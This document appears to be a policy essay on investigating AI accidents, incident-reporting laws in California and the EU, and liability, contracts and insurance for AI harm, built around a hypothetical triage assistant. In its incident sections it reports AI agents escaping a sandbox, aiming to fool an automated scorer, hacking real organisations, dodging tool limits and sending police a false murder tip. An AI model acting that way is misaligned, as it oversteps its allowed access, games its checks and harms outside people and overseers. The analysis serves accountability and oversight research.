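Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion comes from OpenAI. This is typical of AI accidents. A victim may notice that something went wrong, but the developer usually holds the logs, test results and old model versions that would explain it. The triage patient may not suspect the assistant, because one missed heart attack looks like a mistake by a tired nurse.

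### What records would explain the triage accident?

An investigator could give the assistant the same patient again and change one detail at a time. If the ranking jumps to urgent when the investigator adds chest pain, the assistant probably has a general weakness with heart attacks that lack it. If last month's version ranks the same patient as urgent, an update probably caused the error. To run these tests and judge what people did, the investigator would need several records:

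| Record | Who holds it | What it would help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Exact versions and settings of the model and the assistant | Laboratory and vendor | Can anyone reproduce the ranking? |
| Symptoms and vital signs as the assistant received them | Hospital or vendor | Did someone enter them wrongly? |
| The patient's score, the cut-off and the time | Hospital or vendor | How close was the patient to counting as urgent? |
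| What the nurse saw and did | Hospital | Did the nurse really check the ranking? |
| The rota and the number of people waiting | Hospital | Did the nurse have time to check? |
| Dated test results and warnings | Laboratory and vendor | Who knew about the weakness, and whom did they tell? |

Even if the laboratory has kept the old version of its model, one repeat proves little, because many language models generate text partly at random. Running 100 repeats can help distinguish a consistent weakness in the assistant, where 97 give a low ranking, from a rare error, where only three do.

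The EU's AI Act will make the vendor keep its technical documentation for ten years, but the minimum for logs is six months. A patient who first sees a lawyer after a year might therefore obtain the vendor's test results but not the score the assistant gave them. Hospitals could prevent this by saving the logs for every patient who suffers serious harm, even if no one has complained.

Learning of a failure also depends on somebody searching the records. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The scan missed some transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company found a fourth case, from January, only in August, while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to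 about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

The wider search is reassuring, but outsiders couldn't repeat it without Anthropic's records, and Claude was reviewing the conduct of other Claude models. The fourth case suggests that a request from outside can expose a gap in a company's own search.

### What American states require developers to report

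California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents". All three laws define the term identically, according to Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. There are four kinds:

1. **Tampering or theft.** Someone accesses, changes or steals a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
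2. **Catastrophe.** A catastrophic risk comes true, which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. **Loss of control.** The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

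California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to tell the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. A California report needs to include only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must publish anonymized yearly summaries.

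The legislature states in the findings of *California SB 53* (2025) that prompt reports should inform authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks". The law's definition of a reportable incident does not serve this purpose well, because the first three kinds of incident apply only after someone has been hurt or the damage is enormous. Arnold and Llerena point out that governments would probably hear about a disaster on that scale anyway.

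None of these laws would help the triage patient. A wrong ranking is not a loss of control in any ordinary sense, and the vendor is probably too small for the laws to cover. If US regulators treat the assistant as a medical device, different rules apply. The hospital must report a serious injury to the vendor within ten working days, but only if it suspects the assistant played a part. The vendor generally has 30 days to tell the Food and Drug Administration.

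### Why the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the threshold

Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that California said the intrusion did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the law's deception category could apply.

Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, but noted that they might simply have used every available means to finish the task. The outside review in August found that the agents aimed to fool the automated scorer, which makes it easier to argue that they were deceptive. But a scorer is not clearly a safety control. The isolated environment certainly was one, but the agents got out of it by exploiting software flaws, which is more like bypassing a control than deceiving someone.

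California's AI law excludes cases where a model deceives its developer during a test designed to bring out "this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly. The narrower reading fits the wording better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer. OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks, not to see whether agents would deceive their developer or attack a real company.

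The hardest element to satisfy is that the incident showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents had carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, which the law's definition of catastrophic risk covers. But the definition also requires a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, and Arnold and Llerena consider the intrusion far short of that.

The state's conclusion is therefore reasonable, but the test is a bad way to decide whether a company must report. A developer might need weeks of investigation to learn whether its agents deceived it or how dangerous they were. Arnold and Llerena object that reports are supposed to produce this information, so a law should not require developers to have it before they report.

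### Shorter deadlines and lower thresholds in Europe

The AI Act uses a lower threshold. Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report a "serious incident" to the national authority once it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. A serious injury to one person is enough. Article 55 separately requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines for these reports.

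| Incident | High-risk systems, Article 73 | Most capable general-purpose models, code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The five-day deadline fits the Hugging Face intrusion much better than anything in California's law. Whether it applies is still debatable, because the Act's duties apply to models that developers place on the EU market, and the research model that did most of the damage was never for sale.

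Article 73 also protects evidence. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. So the vendor could not quietly retrain the assistant and then report that it works well.

Article 73 can do little before December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply. Even then, if the triage assistant is a medical device, reports of physical harm fall under the EU's medical device rules instead, which set similar deadlines. Both sets of rules depend on someone connecting the injury with the software, and the vendor may never hear of the accident if the hospital records it as the nurse's mistake.

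### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic described unintended actions by Claude on real websites in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude had exploited software flaws to run commands on servers, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on one of its tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

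In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

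The police did not know that Anthropic's Claude had submitted a false tip until the company told them. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Nearly all of that delay was in detection. Claude submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. The police and several news outlets date Anthropic's call to 7 October, nine days later, while Anthropic dates it to 8 October. If SB 53 had covered false tips, Anthropic would have met the law's 15-day deadline, because the deadline runs from discovery. Such a deadline requires companies to report what they find but gives them no reason to look, and a company that barely monitors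 its models will have less to report.

Anthropic said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and that it had suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. The tip does seem to have had minimal impact, partly by luck, because the spam filter kept it from reaching a detective. Outsiders cannot check the claim about impact for most of the other cases because Anthropic did not name the organisations. It said that they had asked not to be named and that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons to withhold the names from the public, but not from a regulator.

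Outsiders learned of another incident from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that was testing Claude Mythos 5. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) recounts that the institute published the findings itself on 4 August. The institute could do so because it had run the tests and held the records.

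Google's Gemini guessed its way into three real companies' websites during a test in May. Google disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* approached it, according to a Verge report that Bot Mutiny summarised in September. KQED had warned in July that silence from Google DeepMind and other developers did not mean that nothing had happened.

### Changing the reporting laws

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI had not supported SB 53 until after the governor signed it. A duty to monitor would address the problem with deadlines that run from discovery. But OpenAI defined the incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its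 confidential information. That definition would cover the Hugging Face intrusion but not the false tip, because the police form was open to anyone.

The request came in the last days of California's legislative session. On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026). The Governor of California's office (2026) published the agencies' recommendations on 18 November. They include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown.

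By early December these were still proposals. Newsom said four lawmakers had drafted bills and that he would issue another order to help agencies prepare for them. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised "full incident reporting", according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026).

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on what the government could learn from an incident. Developers would report events that were unexpected, showed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or exposed a failure of safety or security. They could send a brief notice first and a full account after containing the problem. Agencies would have the power to investigate and to adjust the rules. The brief notice is the best part of this proposal, because a company could send it before knowing exactly what its model had done or why.

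A wider reporting duty could also send the state more trivial reports than it can handle. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the main choices California faces. A small office could read a short notice about each of the 80 losses of control that the state alleges at OpenAI, but only a small fraction of the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in Anthropic's search, most of which were presumably harmless. One workable compromise would be to require developers to notify the state immediately whenever a model affects an outside organisation without permission, and to summarise everything else quarterly.

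California's law does not require developers to tell the victim, either, though the state's data breach law already requires hacked companies to notify the people affected. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

### What public databases can and cannot show

Public databases collect AI incidents that companies have no duty to report. The AI Incident Database relies mostly on news stories, and the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that gathers news stories automatically. The databases therefore mostly contain incidents that journalists notice. A faked video of a film star may attract 50 articles, while the triage patient's four-hour wait attracts none. Stories in English or about famous companies are also easier to find.

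A count of incidents is also a poor measure of a product's safety unless one knows how many people used it. Suppose a database lists ten missed heart attacks for one triage assistant and two for another. If the first has ranked 100,000 patients and the second 1,000, the second has 20 times as many recorded misses per patient. A rise in the total could mean that AI is causing more harm, that more people are using it, or that reporters have become more interested.

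Databases are better for spotting patterns. If patients at three hospitals report the same failure involving jaw pain, a regulator has reason to ask the vendor for its tests. News stories rarely explain the failure, because journalists seldom know which version of a model was running or what its developer had already discovered.

### An accident board for AI

To learn the cause, an outside investigator needs the power to obtain records. The NTSB can compel companies to produce evidence, and it decides which questions to ask. The researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face intrusion saw OpenAI's records only because OpenAI had invited them.

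The NTSB still depends on the companies it investigates. It lets manufacturers and operators join as "parties" because they understand their own equipment, but it does not let lawyers or insurers represent them. It controls what the parties publish during an investigation, and in 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California for releasing information early. An AI board would need similar help from the developer to run an unreleased model or read its logs, and would need to control what the developer could publish.

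A board for AI would have more trouble choosing its cases than one for aviation. Airliner crashes are obvious and rare enough to investigate individually, while wrong rankings are common and each looks minor from outside. An AI board could instead look for the same weakness in 40 missed heart attacks from several hospitals, and keep full investigations for events like the Hugging Face intrusion.

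California has started to organise independent checks of AI systems. Two laws Newsom signed in 2026 set up a framework for organisations that verify these systems and a register of AI auditors. The laws could help to find a weakness before an accident, but neither creates a body to investigate accidents that have happened.

### Leveson's systems method

Even with every record, investigators can stop looking once they find a human mistake. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who studied the Therac-25 accidents, developed a method to prevent this. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines at each level are supposed to keep the level below within safe limits, and they need feedback to know whether they are succeeding. An accident means these controls were inadequate, even if every component worked as its designers intended.

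Her method for analysing accidents is called CAST. Investigators first identify the hazard and the limits that should have prevented it. They then map who controlled what, and ask what each person or organisation did and why it seemed sensible at the time. Finally they look for problems that cross levels, such as poor communication or gradual changes in working habits. An analysis of the triage case might find:

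| Level | What should have controlled the risk | Why it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Ranking possible heart attacks as urgent | Its training records included few patients without chest pain |
| Nurse | Checking the ranking against the patient | The nurse had three minutes and no warning about jaw pain |
| Hospital managers | Making sure that nurses catch wrong rankings | They had never measured how many the nurses caught |
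| Vendor | Fixing or disclosing the weakness | It assumed that nurses would catch the errors |
| Regulator | Demanding evidence that the product was safe | It had looked only at average accuracy |

The vendor relied on the nurses, who relied on the assistant. Neither received feedback that would have corrected the mistake, because nobody compared the rankings with patients' later diagnoses. Retraining the nurse would not fix this. A monthly comparison of low rankings with confirmed heart attacks would reveal such mistakes, and the hospital could send the results to the vendor.

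Leveson is wary of naming a single root cause because the choice often depends on where investigators stopped looking. A CAST-style analysis of the Tempe crash would have given as much prominence to the missing feedback about drivers' attention, and to the managers who failed to collect it, as to the driver.

The method takes time and inside access, and investigators still have to decide how far up the chain of responsibility to look, since they could always add the legislature or the voters. It is better for preventing accidents than for dividing liability, because it does not rank the contributors. A court could not use it to determine whether the vendor deserves 30% of the fault or 60%.

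### Confidential reports and victims' evidence

Investigators learn more when people can admit mistakes without fear of punishment. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers can report safety problems to NASA, which has no power to discipline them and removes their names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations reported within ten days. A similar scheme for AI could take reports from a nurse who catches a wrong ranking or an engineer who sees agents using a forbidden message board.

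But a victim may need the same information to win a lawsuit. The aviation scheme reduces this conflict by excluding accidents and crimes from its protection. If a doctor notices the triage patient in time, there is no injury to sue over, so confidentiality does that patient little harm. The case for secrecy is much weaker once a patient suffers permanent damage.

After an accident, the law can separate facts from opinions. US law bars the NTSB's conclusions about probable cause from lawsuits for damages, but lets claimants use its investigators' factual reports. US patient safety law can keep a hospital's internal analysis of an error confidential while leaving the medical record available. In the triage case, the patient should get the logs, test results and version history, while the nurse's frank account to investigators could stay confidential.

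Near misses are difficult to handle because an early report may prove that the vendor knew about a weakness before it harmed a patient. The law could protect the report but leave the underlying test results open to claimants. If the law protected the results too, a vendor could hide its most damaging evidence by sending it to a confidential scheme. Some engineers might write down less if claimants could see their test results, but a requirement to keep test records would limit this.

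When a developer or hospital reports an injury confidentially, the law could also require it to send the injured person a short notice with the date and the name of the system. That person could then ask for the logs before the six months are up.

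## Who pays when contracts, insolvency or insurance stand in the way?

A patient who obtains the logs and wins in court may still not collect damages. The liable company may be insolvent, and its insurer may refuse to pay. A contract between companies may also shift the loss from the one held liable to another.

### What developers' contracts say

If the vendor built the triage assistant on a model from Anthropic or OpenAI, it probably accepted the developer's standard business terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cap each side's liability to the other at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap applies to negligence and strict product liability as well as breach of contract, and the terms exclude lost profits and other indirect losses. Anthropic supplies its models "as is", and the customer must decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person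 should review it.

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement has a similar 12-month limit, with exceptions for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. It also excludes most indirect losses. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, lists that exclusion as common and records it on 292 of 352 platforms (*Exclusion of indirect and consequential damages*).

Both developers also indemnify business customers against claims that a model infringes intellectual property, which means they promise to cover the cost of those claims. OpenAI's *Service Terms* extend this promise to the output that enterprise customers use or distribute. Neither developer's standard contract offers the same protection when a model's mistake injures someone.

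In return, the vendor, as the customer, gives indemnities that the fee limit does not cap. OpenAI's agreement requires the vendor to cover claims related to any application it built. Anthropic's requires it to cover only claims related to the vendor's inputs and data, or to uses that Anthropic forbids. But a patient's symptoms are inputs, so Anthropic could argue that a claim about a wrong ranking relates to them. The vendor would reply that the data were correct and the error came from the model.

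Restrictions on use can add to the vendor's costs. OpenAI's customers may not process protected health information without signing a separate healthcare addendum. A vendor that processed it without one would have broken the contract, giving OpenAI another ground to demand an indemnity.

Developers have a reasonable case for such terms, because they sell one model for thousands of purposes and cannot price the risk of each. But the terms leave the vendor with the risk of a model it cannot fully inspect. Developers' promises about intellectual property suggest that they can accept some of their customers' risks when they want the business.

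### What a contract cannot take from the patient

The patient can sue the laboratory for $1 million even if the laboratory's contract with the vendor limits liability to $40,000, because the fee limit does not bind a patient who never agreed to it.

A hospital deals with patients directly and could ask them to sign a liability waiver on arrival. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce such a waiver, partly because someone who needs treatment is in no position to bargain.

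The Product Liability Directive's ban on contractual limits protects consumers, and so does a 1993 EU directive under which unfair terms in a chatbot's contract do not bind consumers who accepted them. The 1993 directive's list of terms that may be unfair includes any that limit a company's liability for a consumer's death or injury. The vendor gets neither protection because it is a business.

### Who ends up with the $1 million loss

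Suppose a court awards the patient $1 million, and the vendor had paid the laboratory $40,000 over the previous year. The final losses depend on whom the patient can sue, what the contract says and how much money the vendor has:

| What happens | Vendor loses | Laboratory loses | Patient loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor pays, then claims from the laboratory up to the fee limit | At least $960,000 | At most $40,000 | $0 |
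| The laboratory pays, then claims under the vendor's indemnity | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| The same, but the vendor has only $300,000 | $300,000 | $700,000 | $0 |
| Only the vendor is liable, and it has only $300,000 | $300,000 | $0 | $700,000 |

The laboratory might not owe even the $40,000, because it could call the vendor's payment to the patient an indirect loss.

The contract shifts the loss towards the vendor whenever it applies, so the laboratory has little financial reason to fix a weakness that only it may be able to see. The vendor can try to pass the loss on by making the hospital indemnify it for any ranking a nurse failed to check. A large hospital group could refuse, but a small hospital might have to accept.

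For the patient, the contract matters less than whether a second company is liable. In the last row, the patient loses $700,000 because there is nobody else to sue.

### When the harm exceeds what the company is worth

The same shortfall can occur on a much larger scale, and it gives a company less reason to be careful before any accident happens. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm:

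- Expected harm: 1% × $100 billion = $1 billion
- Expected liability: 1% × $10 billion = $100 million

The developer's expected liability is only a tenth of the $1 billion expected harm, because it cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a $100 million precaution would halve the risk. Skipping it would be negligent under the Learned Hand test, because it would prevent $500 million of expected harm. But skipping it is cheaper for the developer, because the precaution would reduce its expected liability by only $50 million.

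The incentive is even weaker for precautions that make a disaster smaller. A shutdown system that cut the damage from $100 billion to $20 billion would prevent $800 million of expected harm but save the developer nothing, since either accident would bankrupt it. Strict liability does not solve this problem. Weil's punitive damages for near misses are meant to collect the money while the company can still pay.

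In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) considers which AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that private insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but many start-ups could not. OpenAI's survival would have depended on whether its investors put in more money. These companies' finances have changed a great deal since 2025, so the list is only a rough guide.

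Trout concludes that competition distorts developers' decisions more than the prospect of insolvency does, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. That may be right, but it is a guess about how two people would behave. The $20 billion figure is also a limit on insurance, and the harm from an accident could exceed it. If an accident caused a trillion dollars of damage, the largest companies would be in the same position as the $10 billion developer.

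### Insurers exclude generative AI

Insurers can pay victims when a company cannot. Most liability policies used to contain no wording about AI, so insurers may have covered AI accidents without charging for the risk. The industry calls this "silent AI". Trout notes that courts tend to read ambiguous policies in the policyholder's favour, which gives insurers a reason to be explicit about AI coverage.

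In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes three. The broadest removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover. Another removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation. The third removes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's finished products, which is the part the triage vendor would need.

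*Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the exclusions define generative AI as a model trained on data that can create content or responses. The triage assistant displays only a ranking, but the general-purpose model it runs on can write text. An insurer could therefore argue that the patient's injury arose out of generative AI. The vendor would answer that it used the model to sort patients, not to create anything. As of July, no leading case had shown how courts would read the wording.

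The insurer W. R. Berkley has a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and fiduciary duties. It applies to any use or development of AI and to a policyholder's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI.

Nobody yet knows how many insurers will use these exclusions. A lawyer told Insurance Journal that she expected insurers to adopt them quickly. A Verisk executive who helped write the standard forms said that without exclusions, insurers might refuse some customers altogether. Some British insurers are instead writing AI cover into their policies, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still did not mention AI.

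Insurance already leaves some AI losses partly unpaid. In a survey by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, one in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss or claim in the previous year. Insurance fully covered just over half of those losses.

Exclusions could also change whom victims sue. If the vendor's policy excludes AI but the hospital's malpractice policy still covers a nurse's mistakes, the patient's lawyer has a reason to focus on the nurse.

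### Policies written for AI

A smaller group of insurers sells cover specifically for AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 26 policies, endorsements and exclusions, and declared no financial interest in the insurers. Four of the products are:

| Product | What it covers | Scale or start |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | A company's guarantee that its AI will perform as promised | Since 2018 |
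| Armilla | Liability for errors by models and agents | Up to $25 million |
| AIUC | Liability for failures by AI agents | $50 million, tied to an audit |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI | Since January 2026 |

Armilla requires ongoing assessments of a model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) ties its cover to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1.

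A $50 million policy could compensate 50 triage patients with losses of $1 million each, but it would cover almost none of the losses from a $100 billion disaster. Trout adds that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so the economy is largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

Leung and colleagues relied on insurers' public descriptions of their cover, so their comparison can't show which claims insurers would pay. They also report that the cover does not match recorded accidents. A companion study of 3,054 incidents found none caused by model drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change, although seven products cover it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent problem. But drift may be more common than this suggests, because if the triage assistant slowly got worse at recognising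 heart attacks, newspapers would probably not report it.

### One fault, many claims

Software can repeat a mistake at every hospital that uses it. Suppose a bad update makes an AI assistant miss 40 heart attacks, each causing a $1 million loss. The vendor's policy pays up to $5 million per claim and $10 million a year. The insurer would pay $5 million if the 40 cases count as one claim and $10 million if they count separately, leaving at least $30 million of the $40 million loss uncovered.

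Counting the claims separately can also hurt the victims. If the vendor had to pay the first $1 million of every claim itself, the insurer would owe nothing on 40 separate claims. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan warn that it could be hard to decide whether an AI tool's repeated errors count as one claim or many. The vendor should agree with its insurer on how to count them before it releases an update.

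The insurer has a bigger problem if many of its customers use the same model. It might cover 1,000 vendors, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. If their failures are independent, it can expect about ten claims a year, and rarely more than 20. But if the vendors all use one model and fail together when it fails, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion at once. The average cost is $10 million a year in both cases, but only the second requires $1 billion in reserve.

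Leung and colleagues consider this the only new insurance problem that AI creates, and they found no public product that covers it across many customers. Vendors can reduce the risk by keeping a model from a second laboratory ready as a backup, provided they have tested it as thoroughly as their main model.

Insurers faced a similar problem with cyberattacks. In a 2019 bulletin, the Lloyd's of London market told them to state clearly whether they covered such attacks. A separate market for cyber insurance then grew to more than $15 billion in yearly premiums, according to Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI*. AI is harder to separate from other risks because its output becomes part of a company's own conduct, so the missed heart attack is both an AI failure and an ordinary medical mistake.

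### Do insurers reduce risk or only price it?

Insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company that doesn't pay for its mistakes has less reason to avoid them. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers can counter it by leaving part of each loss with the customer, charging more for risky conduct, inspecting the customer's work or refusing cover. Insurance reduces harm overall only if these measures prevent more harm than the insurance encourages.

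*Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence* (Saunders-Medina, 2025) summarises a RAND panel whose participants thought insurers were well placed to demand testing, documentation and monitoring. One of the four panellists was an executive of an insurance trade association, and the summary gives no data on whether such demands reduce accidents. Trout works for AIUC, which would gain from wider use of AI insurance, but describes evidence on both sides. Insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, but they have also underpriced policies to win customers and encouraged box-ticking and the hiding of information.

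Anaesthesia is one of the more encouraging examples. From 1985, American researchers studied insurers' files on settled malpractice claims and found many breathing problems that better monitoring could have prevented. Anaesthetists adopted stricter monitoring standards, and both injuries and premiums fell. Insurers deserve only part of the credit, since doctors led the work and equipment was also improving, but the insurers' files let researchers find patterns that no single hospital could see.

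AI insurers do not yet have such files. None of the dedicated products that Leung and colleagues studied had published data on its losses, and Armilla and AIUC had been selling cover for less than two years. So there is no good evidence that AI insurance has made any system safer. An insurer that would pay for a missed heart attack has a better reason to examine the vendor's tests than an auditor who only collects a fee, but if it is competing for customers, it also has a reason to make its audit easy to pass.

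### Compulsory insurance and minimum capital

For ordinary accidents, the law could require vendors to carry liability insurance, as it does for drivers. The vendor in the triage case had only $300,000, but a few million dollars of cover would have paid the patient in full. A fund could pay victims when a company has broken this rule. The EU's Product Liability Directive lets member states set up compensation schemes for victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without using public money.

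Catastrophes are harder. The table returns to the $10 billion developer and the $100 million precaution that would halve its risk.

| Rule | What the precaution saves the developer | Worth buying? | Money for victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $50 million | No | $10 billion |
| Developer must have $30 billion of its own | $150 million | Yes | $30 billion |
| Developer must buy $20 billion of cover, and the premium follows the risk | $150 million | Yes | $30 billion |
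| The same cover, but with a fixed premium | $50 million | No | $30 billion |

Requiring $30 billion in capital would exclude most start-ups and leave the field to the largest companies. Compulsory insurance would exclude fewer companies, but it improves safety only if insurers notice a developer's precautions and lower its premium. To do that, they would need to tell a 1% risk from a 0.5% risk without any past catastrophes to study. Even with $30 billion available, victims would still be $70 billion short.

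Trout favours a narrow rule that requires developers to insure only against catastrophes, ideally through a single mutual insurer that they own together. They could not meet the requirement by insuring themselves through their own subsidiaries. A single insurer could compare all the developers' safety practices, and no rival could undercut it with lax standards. But the developers would own the insurer that inspects them, so it would need inspectors they could not dismiss.

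### The nuclear model

The United States has had a similar requirement for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large reactor must have about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the reactors contribute to a shared pool, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Every operator therefore has a financial interest in how carefully the others work.

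The act also caps the industry's liability at the amount this system can provide. Kierans and colleagues, who draw on the act as a model for AI, say the cap ensures quick compensation but does nothing to limit the damage itself. They suggest that a cap could reward AI laboratories for adopting strict, federally certified safety practices. That might persuade developers to cooperate, but a developer whose liability is capped at $16 billion has no financial reason to prevent damage above that figure.

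Unlimited liability does not guarantee payment either. Japan did not cap nuclear operators' liability, but after the 2011 Fukushima disaster the plant's owner needed enormous state support to compensate victims.

A government can promise in advance to cover the largest losses. American legislators did this for terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers more than $40 billion and led them to restrict cover (Insurance Business, *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*). Leung and colleagues think a state guarantee could absorb the largest AI losses but would also create the most moral hazard, so companies and insurers would have to bear a substantial share of the losses first. They expect private pools to form before any state guarantee, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

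### Rules that apply before the harm

A regulator could require the developer to take the $100 million precaution, whether the company was worth $10 billion or $10 million and whether or not an insurer had noticed the risk. This is the main reason to regulate catastrophic risks in advance, as van der Merwe and colleagues recommend, and to treat insurance as a supplement.

But the regulator must know which precaution to require, and developers usually understand their systems better than officials do. Giving inspectors access to developers' test results could narrow that gap. An insurer with billions of dollars at stake might also spot a danger that the rules missed, and the law could require the insurer to report its findings to the regulator.
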